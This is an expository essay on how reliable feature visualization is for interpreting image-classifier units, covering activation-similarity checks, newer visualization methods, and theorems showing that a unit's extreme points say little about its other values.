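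The rise near the end is only mildly reassuring, because the search maximises a unit in the last layer, and one would expect the layers just before it to respond somewhat as they do to photographs of the class. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers don't show that the network reached them by the same path.

### What follows from a different path

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This follows if an explanation must show the steps by which the network gets from a photograph to an answer. A user who sees whiskers and fur in a visualization may infer that the network recognises photographed cats through units for whiskers and fur. If that were right, the middle layers would respond similarly to visualizations and photographs, but they mostly didn't. Differences in the earliest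 layers matter less, since a picture can have strange colours and still show the right parts of an object.

The visualization does at least show an image that strongly excites the unit. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but recommend against using it to confirm them.

The check may also exaggerate the difference because it compares activations position by position. In the largest layer, it compares 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions. Visualizations often repeat one motif across the whole image, while a photograph may show a single object in the middle, so the correlation could be low even if the same channels respond to both. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, but probably less.

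The correlation also counts all activations in a layer, including those that have no effect on the unit. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives an example from ResNet-50, where a photograph of an animal strongly activates one channel at the ears and another in the background, but only the ears matter to the unit being studied. A visualization without the background would explain that unit better, but it would be less similar to the photograph. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the network as a whole responds differently to visualizations, but weaker evidence that the parts relevant to a given unit do. Averaging each channel over all positions and weighting activations by their effect on the unit would show how much of the gap remains.

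### Are synthetic images merely unusual?

A reviewer of the paper asked whether visualizations fail the check only because they are unlike the network's training data. Geirhos and colleagues investigated this with ImageNet-V2 and NINCO, the two datasets they had used to test their manipulated networks. Standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet, and NINCO's photographs are even less like the training data.

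They recalculated both reference values from each dataset and kept the original correlations for the visualizations. In both datasets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other inside the network than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. If unfamiliarity were enough to disrupt the network's processing, these unfamiliar photographs would have resembled each other much less, and the visualizations would have looked better by comparison.

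This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but visualizations may still be far more unusual than anything in NINCO, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. The control also compares NINCO photographs only with each other, and two photographs of the same unfamiliar animal may activate the network similarly just because they look alike. The visualizations were compared with images of a different kind, so comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer parallel.

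But the visualizations could still mislead even if the objection were right. People look at them to learn how the network handles photographs. If the network handles the visualizations differently, users can draw the same false conclusion whether or not the images' strangeness is the reason.

### Why passing the check is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, and give an example of a misleading picture that would pass. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass but not the cow. If the unit's visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process it much like the photographs, so it will pass the check. A user would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

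The check could even give the wrong picture a higher score here. A visualization showing only grass would describe the unit correctly, but it would probably score lower because the photographs also contain cows. So a low score doesn't always mean the visualization is wrong, and calling the check strictly necessary seems too strong.

Real classifiers do rely on such coincidences. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) examines the class "dog sled" in a version of ResNet-50. The dataset it uses labels the five most active features for each class as essential or incidental. For "dog sled", all five were incidental, and none included a sled. A user would learn very little about what this network depends on from a realistic picture of a dog sled.

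Top natural images pass automatically because they are photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. But they can contain the same coincidences.

### Newer ways to make the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on a single, older network and only for units in its last layer. They note that other networks might give different results. Görgün and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from other networks. They made visualizations for the class units of several classifiers and fed each picture back into the network it came from. ResNet-50 assigned only 21.3% of the standard method's pictures to the intended class, while ConvNeXt, a more recent network, assigned 60.1%. Maximising one class unit doesn't prevent other class units from rising even further. For example, the newer method MACO produced a picture for "Maltese dog" that ResNet-50 classified as a silky terrier, with "coral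 reef" in second place.

VITAL, their own method, records how strong and weak activations are distributed within each channel in several layers for 50 photographs of the class. Instead of maximising the activation, it then adjusts a synthetic image until the image's activations are distributed similarly. A picture full of repeated eyes would produce too many strong activations in a channel that responds to eyes, so VITAL moves away from it.

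Görgün and colleagues also asked CLIP, which had played no part in making the pictures, to identify the class.

| Method | Pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class | Pictures that CLIP assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard feature visualization | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |

CLIP identified 69.1% of real photographs, so VITAL's pictures were almost as recognisable. The ResNet-50 figures are less informative because DeepInversion optimises the network's own classification directly. It scores 100%, but CLIP couldn't identify most of its pictures.

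A more recognisable picture can be less accurate. VITAL can weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, to leave out things like the grass around a bird when the unit detects beaks. With this weighting, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, focused on the cap and the colour of the spores. Without it, the picture looked more like a whole mushroom, including parts that seem to matter little to the classification. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between what people find easy to interpret and what the model uses.

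Other recent methods use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. Carnemolla and colleagues search for a text prompt whose generated images activate the chosen unit. Zhou and colleagues instead push the image towards higher activation during generation. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image $x$ among natural images and $s(x)$ is the activation, their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw images from

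$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

With $\beta = 0$, the result is an ordinary image unrelated to the unit. A larger $\beta$ favours stronger activation, while $p(x)$ keeps the image plausible. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. Four people who didn't know which method had made which images rated how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the search to features inside diffusion models, starting from an image that already reflects the chosen feature.

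Geirhos and colleagues recommended running their check on every new visualization method. The main evaluations of VITAL, DEXTER and EnergyDPS don't include it, and rely mostly on recognisability, image quality, human ratings and activation strength. VITAL might score well on the check, since it matches activations in several layers. But it matches only their distribution, not their positions, so a high score isn't guaranteed.

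A network may also process a synthetic image differently from a photograph, even if the image looks realistic. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared a ResNet's responses to photographs and to matching images generated by Stable Diffusion. In one comparison, 38 of 64 neurons were less active for the generated images, not far from the half expected by chance. In another, which used a smaller selection of neurons, 17 of 20 were less active.

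A generator can also leave out patterns the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues accept that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the model. If a classifier relied on a faint texture people wouldn't notice, a method that always produces plausible photographs might never show it.

### A method that passed

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method whose evaluation did include the check. The search starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever excites the unit, with a penalty for moving too far from the photograph inside the network. Leaving out the random crops and noise that the method applies at each step, it maximises

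$$a(x) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\|,$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, $f_\ell(x)$ contains the activations in an early layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Conventional visualizations again did badly, but the accentuated photographs were on average more similar to natural photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. This is possible because each photograph has its own peculiarities, while accentuation strengthens what the class has in common. The high score is partly due to the penalty, which directly keeps some of the activations close to those of a photograph. But the penalty doesn't guarantee a high score throughout the network, since a very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers.

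Visualizations that start from a photograph can mislead too. In one example, the search started from a photograph of an iguana and changed it substantially to maximise the "school bus" unit. A user might conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the iguana, when the original photograph had strongly inhibited that unit. The proposed remedy is to combine the visualization with a heatmap, scaled across many photographs, that hides regions with little influence on the unit.

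### The most activating image

Most of the newer methods no longer seek the highest possible activation, and Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this change. The peak of a distribution over many variables can be very unlike a typical sample from it. For example, if each of the 150,528 numbers in an image independently follows a standard normal distribution, the most probable image is uniform grey, but nearly every sampled image is noise, about 388 standard deviations from the grey one. Similarly, the image that activates a unit most can be unlike the images that typically activate it.

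Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found a practical example in a model that predicts human brain activity from what a person sees. They searched for images that would maximise the predicted activity of a brain region that responds to faces. Their optimised image produced a predicted activity of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for the one face photograph they tested. All five searches produced facial features, but the image with the highest predicted activity wasn't clearly the most face-like. Allowing colour raised the predicted activity only to 0.343 and covered the face with fine artificial texture.

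Bladon and Bent recommend running several searches and choosing a representative picture by eye. That works reasonably well for a brain region whose role neuroscientists already know, but when a unit's role is unknown, the most recognisable picture may be the one that best fits the user's expectations. An auditor would do better to look at all the pictures.

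## What can be inferred about an unknown function from its highest and lowest points?

If a user knows nothing else about a function, its highest and lowest points reveal almost nothing about its other values. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues ask how much one can predict about a complex function from the location of its maximum, and answer "Not much". In their paper, they formalize this intuition in theorems that apply to any method that looks for the most activating image, so a better search or a clearer picture does not avoid this limit.

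### A display and a decoder

"Understanding" a unit is a vague goal, so Geirhos and colleagues instead ask whether the user can predict the unit's activation for a new image. The prediction might have to be exact, or within some error. In the easiest version, the user only has to say whether the activation is nearer to the unit's maximum or its minimum.

Suppose an image consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and that the activation is also scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit is then a function $f$ from $[0,1]^d$ to $[0,1]$. The display consists of the lowest and highest points and the values there:

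$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

This is more than users normally get. A typical feature visualization is a single picture, and nobody knows how close its activation is to the true maximum.

A *decoder* $D$ is any rule that turns the display into a prediction for every input, so $D(\Phi(f))$ is a function. The rule could be a computer program or a person's judgement. The theory assumes only that a decoder makes the same predictions whenever it receives the same display. The decoder's error, $\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty$, is the largest difference between its prediction and the true value at any input.

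### Guessing the midpoint

One decoder ignores both pictures and always predicts the midpoint of the two values, $m = (f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$. Since $f(x)$ is never below $f_{\min}$ or above $f_{\max}$, subtracting $m$ gives

$$-\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2} \;\le\; f(x) - m \;\le\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

for every input $x$. The guess is therefore never wrong by more than half the range. This is Proposition 1 in the paper. For a unit whose activation runs from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5. The pictures are only worth having, for this purpose, if some decoder can use them to guarantee less.

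### Two functions with the same display

Suppose that $f_1$ and $f_2$ have the same display. The decoder must then make the same prediction $g$ for both. At any input $x$,

$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)| \;\le\; |f_1(x) - g(x)| + |g(x) - f_2(x)|.$$

The two errors on the right add up to at least the gap on the left, so the larger error is at least half the gap. At the input where the two functions differ most, any decoder therefore errs on one of them by at least half their largest difference. Nearly everything else in the theory follows from this lemma.

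For example, take two functions of a single input, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that both rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. Each consists of two straight pieces that meet at $x = 0.5$, where $f_1$ equals 0.01 and $f_2$ equals 0.99. Their displays are identical because both functions have their minimum at $x = 0$ and their maximum at $x = 1$. But they differ by 0.98 at $x = 0.5$, so any decoder errs by at least 0.49 on one of them.

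| Prediction | Largest error on $f_1$ | Largest error on $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A straight line from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| $f_1$ itself | 0 | 0.98 |
| $f_2$ itself | 0.98 | 0 |

Someone who knows where the two extremes are would naturally guess a straight line between them, but that guess improves on the midpoint by only 0.01. Moving the middle values closer to 0 and 1 would make the improvement arbitrarily small.

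The same reasoning appears in optimal recovery, the theory of how to estimate a function from partial information. *S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023) explains that the measure of a method in this theory is its worst error over all the functions consistent with the data. *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* (2026) states that, in general, the best guess is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all these candidate functions. The ball's radius is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. For a black box, the candidates can take any value from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$ at a new input, so the centre is the midpoint and the radius is half the range. If only one candidate fits the data, the radius is zero and the user can recover the function exactly. Ruling out candidates in advance may therefore reduce the error, although even quite restrictive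 assumptions often leave too many.

### Black boxes and neural networks

Theorem 1 applies the lemma to whole classes of functions. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of all functions from inputs to activations, or the class of those that neural networks can compute. For every decoder $D$ and every $f$ in $\mathcal{G}$, there is a matching function $f'$ in $\mathcal{G}$ with

$$\Phi(f') = \Phi(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

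No decoder can therefore guarantee a smaller error than the midpoint guess.

For black boxes, we can prove this by changing $f$ at a single input other than the two in the display, such as a particular photograph. One version of $f$ takes the value $f_{\min}$ at the photograph and the other takes $f_{\max}$. Both versions have the original display, but their values at the photograph differ by the full range, so by the lemma any prediction based on the display has an error of at least half the range for one of them. This works for every photograph outside the display, so the display doesn't guarantee a smaller error for any of them.

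A function that jumps at a single image is hardly a realistic model of a network. For neural networks, Geirhos and colleagues use functions like the two in the example, but with middle values of exactly 0 and 1. One stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme points and then rises, while the other rises immediately and reaches the maximum by halfway. The first function is therefore at its lowest along a whole stretch, which creates ties, and the proof allows the display to show any of the tied points. Replacing the flat stretches with slight slopes, as in the example, avoids the ties and still brings the error as close to half the range as one likes.

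Networks can compute these functions exactly. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved that networks whose hidden units set negative results to zero can represent every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, and no others. With one input, a function with $p$ pieces needs at most $p$ hidden units. The two functions in the example therefore need only two units each:

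$$f_1(x) = 0.02\max(0, x) + 1.96\max(0, x - 0.5),$$
$$f_2(x) = 1.98\max(0, x) - 1.96\max(0, x - 0.5).$$

With more inputs, the matching network may have to be larger. Theorem 1 covers networks of any size, so it doesn't guarantee that a matching function fits into one fixed architecture such as Inception-V1.

The theorem also holds for networks that fit some set of training data as well as possible. A dataset for $f_1$ has inputs drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with each input $x$ labelled 1 with probability $f_1(x)$ and 0 otherwise. The best possible prediction is then $f_1(x)$. A second dataset uses $f_2$ instead. At $x = 0.5$, 1% of the labels are 1 in the first dataset and 99% are 1 in the second, so anyone who could inspect the training data would easily tell the functions apart. The proof only requires that such a dataset could exist, not that anyone would collect one.

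### Nearer the maximum or the minimum?

Theorem 2 concerns the easiest version of the test. Write $\mathbf{1}_{f>m}$ for the function that equals 1 wherever $f$ is above the midpoint and 0 elsewhere. For the same classes, for every decoder and every $f$ that isn't constant, there is a matching function $f'$ with

$$\left\|\mathbf{1}_{f' > m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f')) > m}\right\|_\infty = 1.$$

For at least one input, the decoder puts $f'$ on the wrong side of the midpoint. In the example this happens at $x = 0.5$, where the correct answer is "nearer the minimum" for $f_1$ and "nearer the maximum" for $f_2$, but the decoder has to give the same answer for both.

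In Geirhos and colleagues' summary table, black boxes and neural networks get the answer "No" for all three versions of the test. This means they proved that, for any decoder and every function in the class, apart from a few special cases such as constant functions, there is another function with the same display that the decoder gets wrong. This is stronger than finding one function that a decoder gets wrong, but it doesn't mean that every decoder fails on every function, because a decoder that always predicts $f_1$ is right about $f_1$. A "Yes" has a much stricter requirement, that a single decoder be right about every function in the class at every input.

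People can therefore predict some units correctly, and do beat chance in experiments, without contradicting the theorems. But the display doesn't show whether a person's way of reading pictures works for a particular unit.

### One wrong input or many?

Both theorems guarantee only one bad input, which might be an image that nobody would ever use. Geirhos and colleagues go further when they compare their result to the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. They argue that an observer who does better than chance on one function pays for it by doing worse than chance on another. Theorem 2 doesn't imply this by itself, but for black boxes it is easy to prove. Let

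$$f'(x) = f_{\min} + f_{\max} - f(x)$$

at every input except the two in the display, where $f'$ equals $f$. The display stays the same, but every activation above the midpoint is now equally far below it, and the reverse. Someone who answers correctly for 70% of photographs with $f$ will answer correctly for only 30% with $f'$, leaving aside any photographs exactly at the midpoint.

Average errors can be large too. The two-function lemma also applies to averages, because its inequality holds at every input. In the example, the average gap is 0.49, so the average error on one function is at least 0.245. Other pairs give larger errors. Suppose that $f_1$ rises slowly to 0.01 at $x = 0.98$ and then steeply to 1, while $f_2$ reaches 0.99 by $x = 0.02$ and then rises slowly to 1. Their average gap is 0.97, so any decoder has an average error of at least 0.485 on one of them.

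### Does training produce the bad cases?

The obvious objection is that this is a worst case, and that the existence of a matching function is no evidence that a real unit behaves like it. If the feather unit of an image classifier computed the mirrored function above, it would respond weakly to most photographs of feathers and strongly to most other photographs, though its most activating image would still show feathers. A classifier with such a unit in its last layer would make constant mistakes, and training would correct them.

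Researchers have had a similar argument about the original no-free-lunch theorems. One of these states that for every learning method there is a task on which it does badly and another method does perfectly. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that what matters is which tasks actually occur. Real datasets compress well, whereas datasets with random labels hardly compress at all. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, and the researchers found this preference even in untrained language models with random weights. If the bad cases for feature visualization were as complicated as randomly labelled datasets, users could mostly ignore them.

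Geirhos and colleagues answer the worst-case objection by pointing out that their counterexamples need only very simple functions, and that these belong to large families, so they are not picking out strange functions that training would never find. This seems right. In the example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ each take two hidden units, so a preference for simplicity gives a user no reason to expect one rather than the other. But a function can be easy to learn and still fit no data that anyone trains on, so the reply doesn't show that the bad cases are common.

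Geirhos and colleagues accept this. They say the counterexamples may be more or less likely depending on the training data, and that finding out how likely would require a detailed understanding of which networks standard training on realistic data produces. Such an understanding would also resolve some very large open problems in learning theory. They leave open how to extend the negative results to account for the training procedure. They also ask whether an observer could find out in advance, perhaps from the training data, which kind of function they are looking at.

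This question may not be answered soon. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines the popular explanation that large networks do well on new data because the training algorithm is biased towards simple models. Classical theory proves a connection between good performance on new data and the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer explanation relies on a bias towards certain individual models, which needs separate justification.

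How much the objection matters depends on who chose the function. The theorems rule out a guarantee for an honestly trained network, but only experiments can show how often its pictures mislead. The worst case matters more when a developer has something to hide, because the developer can deliberately search for a function whose pictures mislead. The feather unit with the donut picture is such a function, built on purpose from ordinary network parts. Even if such units rarely arise by accident, that is little reassurance to an auditor who can't rule out tampering.

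### An imperfect search

The theory also assumes that the search finds the true maximum and minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi note that the problem is in general non-convex, so it can have many separate peaks, and that following the gradient is only an attempt to reach a local one. In Bladon and Bent's experiments on a model of the human brain, repeated searches for the same region ended at different activations. Even searches that started from the same random seed took different paths because of small irregularities in low-precision arithmetic.

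An imperfect search usually makes the user's position worse. Suppose the true range is 0 to 1, but the search for the maximum gets stuck at 0.6. The user will guess 0.3 and can be wrong by 0.7, instead of the 0.3 that Proposition 1 seems to guarantee. The two-function lemma still holds, since it applies to any display. A local search could in principle produce different pictures for two functions with the same true extremes, and the theorems don't rule out that these differences would be informative. But the fooling circuits show that matching functions exist for local searches too, provided the images in the search stay distinct from photographs.

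Even a perfect search could find a maximum far outside the range that matters. Bladon and Bent warn that their optimised images are more extreme than anything in the natural distribution. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1 over all possible images but never exceeds 0.4 for a photograph. Every photograph is then nearer the minimum, and someone who always gave that answer would be right without having learned anything about the unit. Users generally want to know which photographs activate a unit more than others, and the midpoint of the full range can be a poor dividing line for that.

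### Adding more top images

Showing more images, such as the ten photographs in a dataset that activate the unit most, helps a little. If the minimum is 0 and the tenth-highest activation is 0.8, the remaining photographs in the dataset all have activations between 0 and 0.8. Guessing 0.4 for each of them guarantees an error of at most 0.4 rather than 0.5. The 0.8 limit does not apply to photographs outside the dataset.

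The ten images still don't show where the other photographs fall within that range. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and yet behave very differently, even near those points. One might drop steeply beside each peak while the other stays high. To tell such functions apart, a user needs inputs away from the peaks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes one way to get them, by plotting a network's output along the straight line between two training examples. This plot would immediately distinguish the two functions above, but an image classifier has far more such lines than anyone could inspect.

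There is good evidence that top images leave out a lot in ordinary networks. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. They then added up the sizes of these changes and calculated what share came from the images that activated the channel most.

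| Most activating images included | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.522% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

The effect was more concentrated in later layers, but even in the last group of layers the top 10% of images accounted for only 39.38%.

Lower activations matter partly because they often come from something different, not just a weaker version of what causes the highest ones. One channel in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. A channel that responded only to snow and skiing could have the same top images, so a user who saw only those would have no reason to expect the dogs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports something similar in language models, where the topics of the texts change between the top, middle and bottom of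 a neuron's range.

These units came from normal training, so a function's peak can be a poor guide to the rest even when nobody built it to be. The experiment doesn't show how often a user would be badly wrong, because many of the effects it adds up may be tiny. The top 15 images also had between eight and nine times as much effect each as the average image, so they are a sensible place to start looking. A sample from the whole range of activations would have shown the dogs as well.

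## How much must a user already know about the function?

A user must already know nearly everything about a function to predict the rest of it from its highest and lowest points. Geirhos and colleagues tested a series of assumptions about the function, asking whether any decoder could predict every function that fits each one. Exact prediction is possible for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input. It fails for every broader class they considered, even linear functions of two inputs. A unit in an image classifier can have 150,528 inputs and usually isn't linear.

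Some of the assumptions do help with some inputs, and engineers can build a few of them into a network.

| What the user knows about the function | What the display then settles |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | Nothing beyond the midpoint guess |
| It consists of straight pieces | Nothing beyond the midpoint guess |
| It is monotone | Nothing beyond the midpoint guess |
| It is convex | Inputs near the lowest point |
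| Its slope never exceeds $L$ | Inputs near both points, and more of them if $L$ is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | Whether each input raises or lowers the activation, but not by how much |
| It is linear, with one input | Everything |
| It is constant | Everything |

The list is ordered only roughly from weak to strong. For example, a function can be convex without being monotone. The list isn't exhaustive, and Geirhos and colleagues note that other assumptions might allow better predictions.

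### Monotone and convex functions

A function is monotone if raising its inputs either never lowers the activation or never raises it. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ from the worst-case argument above are both monotone and made of straight pieces, so a user who knows a function has both properties can still do hardly any better than guessing the midpoint.

With many inputs, monotonicity even makes the pictures redundant. If increasing an input can never lower the activation, an image with every value at 0 always gives the lowest activation and an image with every value at 1 always gives the highest, so the user learns only those two activations.

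Geirhos and colleagues prove that even when the user knows the function is convex, the worst error is still at least a quarter of the range. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so between its lowest and highest points it can't rise above the line joining them. For inputs between 0 and 1, the proof compares the straight line $g_1(x) = x$ with a function that stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises to 1. These differ by 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, so any decoder errs by at least 0.25 on one of them.

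A quarter is too optimistic, though. The function

$$g_2(x) = \max(0,\; 100x - 99)$$

is also convex, and it stays at 0 until $x = 0.99$, where the straight line has already reached 0.99. Any decoder therefore errs by at least 0.495 on one of the two. Moving the bend closer to 1 brings the error as close to 0.5 as one likes, so in the worst case convexity gains the user nothing.

Knowing that the function is convex does help on average. If the lowest point is at 0 and the highest at 1, a convex function lies between 0 and $x$. Guessing $x/2$ gives an error of at most $x/2$, which averages 0.25 over all inputs, whereas the midpoint guess is wrong by 0.5 almost everywhere for $g_2$. The user also knows that the function's value is nearer the minimum than the maximum for every input below 0.5. But this advantage mostly disappears for images. If the lowest point is an image of 0s and 1s, the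 upper limit for a photograph is the largest difference between the two images in any single value. At least one of the 150,528 values is likely to differ by nearly 1, so the upper limit is likely to be near 1 as well.

### A limit on the slope

A function has slope limit $L$, also called its Lipschitz constant, if

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$. Suppose that $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$ are the lowest and highest points. The function can't have risen above $Lx$ by the time it reaches $x$, and it has to be high enough there to still reach 1 at the end. Therefore

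$$\max(0,\; 1 - L(1-x)) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min(1,\; Lx).$$

| $L$ | Possible values of $f(0.5)$ | Where "nearer the maximum or minimum" is settled | Best guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Everywhere | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | $x$ below 1/3 or above 2/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | $x$ below 1/4 or above 3/4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | $x$ below 1/20 or above 19/20 | 0.5 |

With $L = 1$, the function must rise at the maximum rate throughout, so it can only be the straight line. With $L = 2$, it can stay at 0 until halfway and still reach 1 at the end, so the user knows no more about $f(0.5)$ than if the function were a black box. Geirhos and colleagues prove that when $L$ is 2 or more, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint, or always identify the nearer extreme.

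In their summary table, the answer to the second question is "Only for small $L$". In this example that means $L = 1$, because some inputs remain undecided for any $L$ above 1. At $L = 1.5$, for instance, $f(0.5)$ could be 0.25 or 0.75, and the middle third of the inputs remains undecided.

When the function has two input variables, even knowing that $L = 1$ is not enough to determine its other values from its lowest and highest points. Geirhos and colleagues measure the distance between two points by the largest change in any single variable. By that measure, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and $\max(x_1, x_2)$ both have a slope limit of 1. If the display may show any of several tied points, it can show $(0,0)$ as the lowest point and $(1,1)$ as the highest for both functions. But at $(1,0)$, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is 0 and $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is 1.

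### Linear functions

Here, a linear function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, so the two points in the display determine it. A constant function is even easier to determine, because the display shows the same value twice.

With two inputs, consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1-c)\,x_1 - c\,x_2 + c.$$

For every $c$ between 0 and 1, the lowest value of $f$ is 0, at $(0,1)$, and the highest is 1, at $(1,0)$. The display is therefore the same for every such $c$. But $f(1,1) = 1 - c$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A user who guesses 0.5 for $f(1,1)$ can be wrong by as much as 0.5, and every other guess can be wrong by more.

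The display does reveal something about a linear function. An input's value in the highest picture is 1 if its weight is positive and 0 if the weight is negative. The range gives the total size of the weights,

$$f_{\max} - f_{\min} = \sum_i |w_i|,$$

but not how this total divides among the inputs. In the example, the sizes are $1-c$ and $c$, which always add up to 1. For an image, one unit could depend almost entirely on a single pixel and another equally on all of them, and both could have the same display. The second picture doesn't help, because the lowest point of a linear function is simply the negative of the highest.

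Geirhos and colleagues list some cases in which a user could still recover a linear function of two inputs exactly. Their proof mistakenly includes functions with extremes at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The function $a x_1 + (1-a) x_2$ has those extremes for every $a$ between 0 and 1, but its value at $(1,0)$ is $a$, so the extremes do not determine the function. The negative result therefore applies to more functions than they allow.

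Knowing that a function is linear still reduces the average error considerably. If the user guesses $c = 0.5$ in the first example, the error at any input is at most $0.5\,|x_1 + x_2 - 1|$. The error is therefore zero along the line between the two displayed points and averages at most 1/6 over the whole square.

How the search limits the image also matters. The theorems assume that each pixel value has its own lower and upper limit, so the search pushes every value to one end. The original search by Erhan and colleagues instead fixed the norm of the whole image at $\rho$. For a linear function with weights $w$, the highest point is then

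$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

so the picture shows the relative size of every weight, and the two activations supply the scale and the constant. With $c = 0.2$ and $\rho = 1$, the highest point in the example is about $(0.97, -0.24)$, while with $c = 0.8$ it is $(0.24, -0.97)$. Geirhos and colleagues mention this exception for unbounded inputs. They add that real inputs are always bounded, but that regularisation could also make the function predictable. For a black box, neither change would make any difference.

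### Getting a slope limit for a real network

To use any of this, an auditor needs a guarantee that the unit belongs to the restricted class. A slope limit is the most practical candidate, because engineers already build networks with one.

Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, points out that calculating the exact limit of an ordinary trained network is NP-hard even for two layers, and so intractable for networks of practical size. An upper bound is easy to get by multiplying the limits of the individual layers. If three layers can stretch the difference between two inputs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, the whole network can stretch it by at most 24. But the layers rarely all stretch in the same direction, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe this bound as typically far too pessimistic. With a very large $L$, a user can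 rule out almost nothing about the function from the display.

The alternative is to train a network in which no layer can increase the difference between two inputs, so the whole network has a slope limit of 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A penalty during training pushes the weights towards the limit but doesn't guarantee that they meet it. A formula can convert any set of trainable numbers into weights that respect the limit. The training algorithm can also be restricted to moving between permitted weights. Units in the middle layers have the same limit, since they depend only on the layers before them.

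People build these slope-limited networks mainly for their guarantee against small malicious changes to the input. If the winning class leads the next one by a margin $M$, no change smaller than $M/\sqrt{2}$ can alter the answer, where the size of a change is its Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. The slope-limited network's answer was guaranteed for changes up to about 0.24.

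The architecture tells the user little beyond the slope limit itself. Goujon proved that these networks can approximate every function with slope limit 1 as closely as one likes, and a computer has checked the proof. Researchers previously had reason to think that the networks could compute only some of these functions, because bending a function requires some inputs to pass through the part of a unit where the output stays at zero, and later layers can't restore the slope that this removes. Goujon's construction moves a set of sample inputs to their target outputs in many small steps, each of which shrinks the result slightly. Using more steps reduces the total shrinkage, from about 12% with ten steps to about 1.2% with a hundred. The networks may have to be very deep, so a limit on their size could still rule some functions out.

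### Why a slope limit says little about photographs

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean distance of 1 is tiny. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by about two thirds of a step on the 255-step brightness scale. Two images that differ by a quarter of the full brightness range in every value are 97 apart.

Suppose that a unit has a slope limit of 1 and activations from 0 to 10. Any image less than 5 away from its feature visualization must have an activation closer to the maximum than to the minimum, but a photograph 97 away could have any activation. The guarantee therefore covers slight changes to the synthetic image, not the photographs the user wants to know about.

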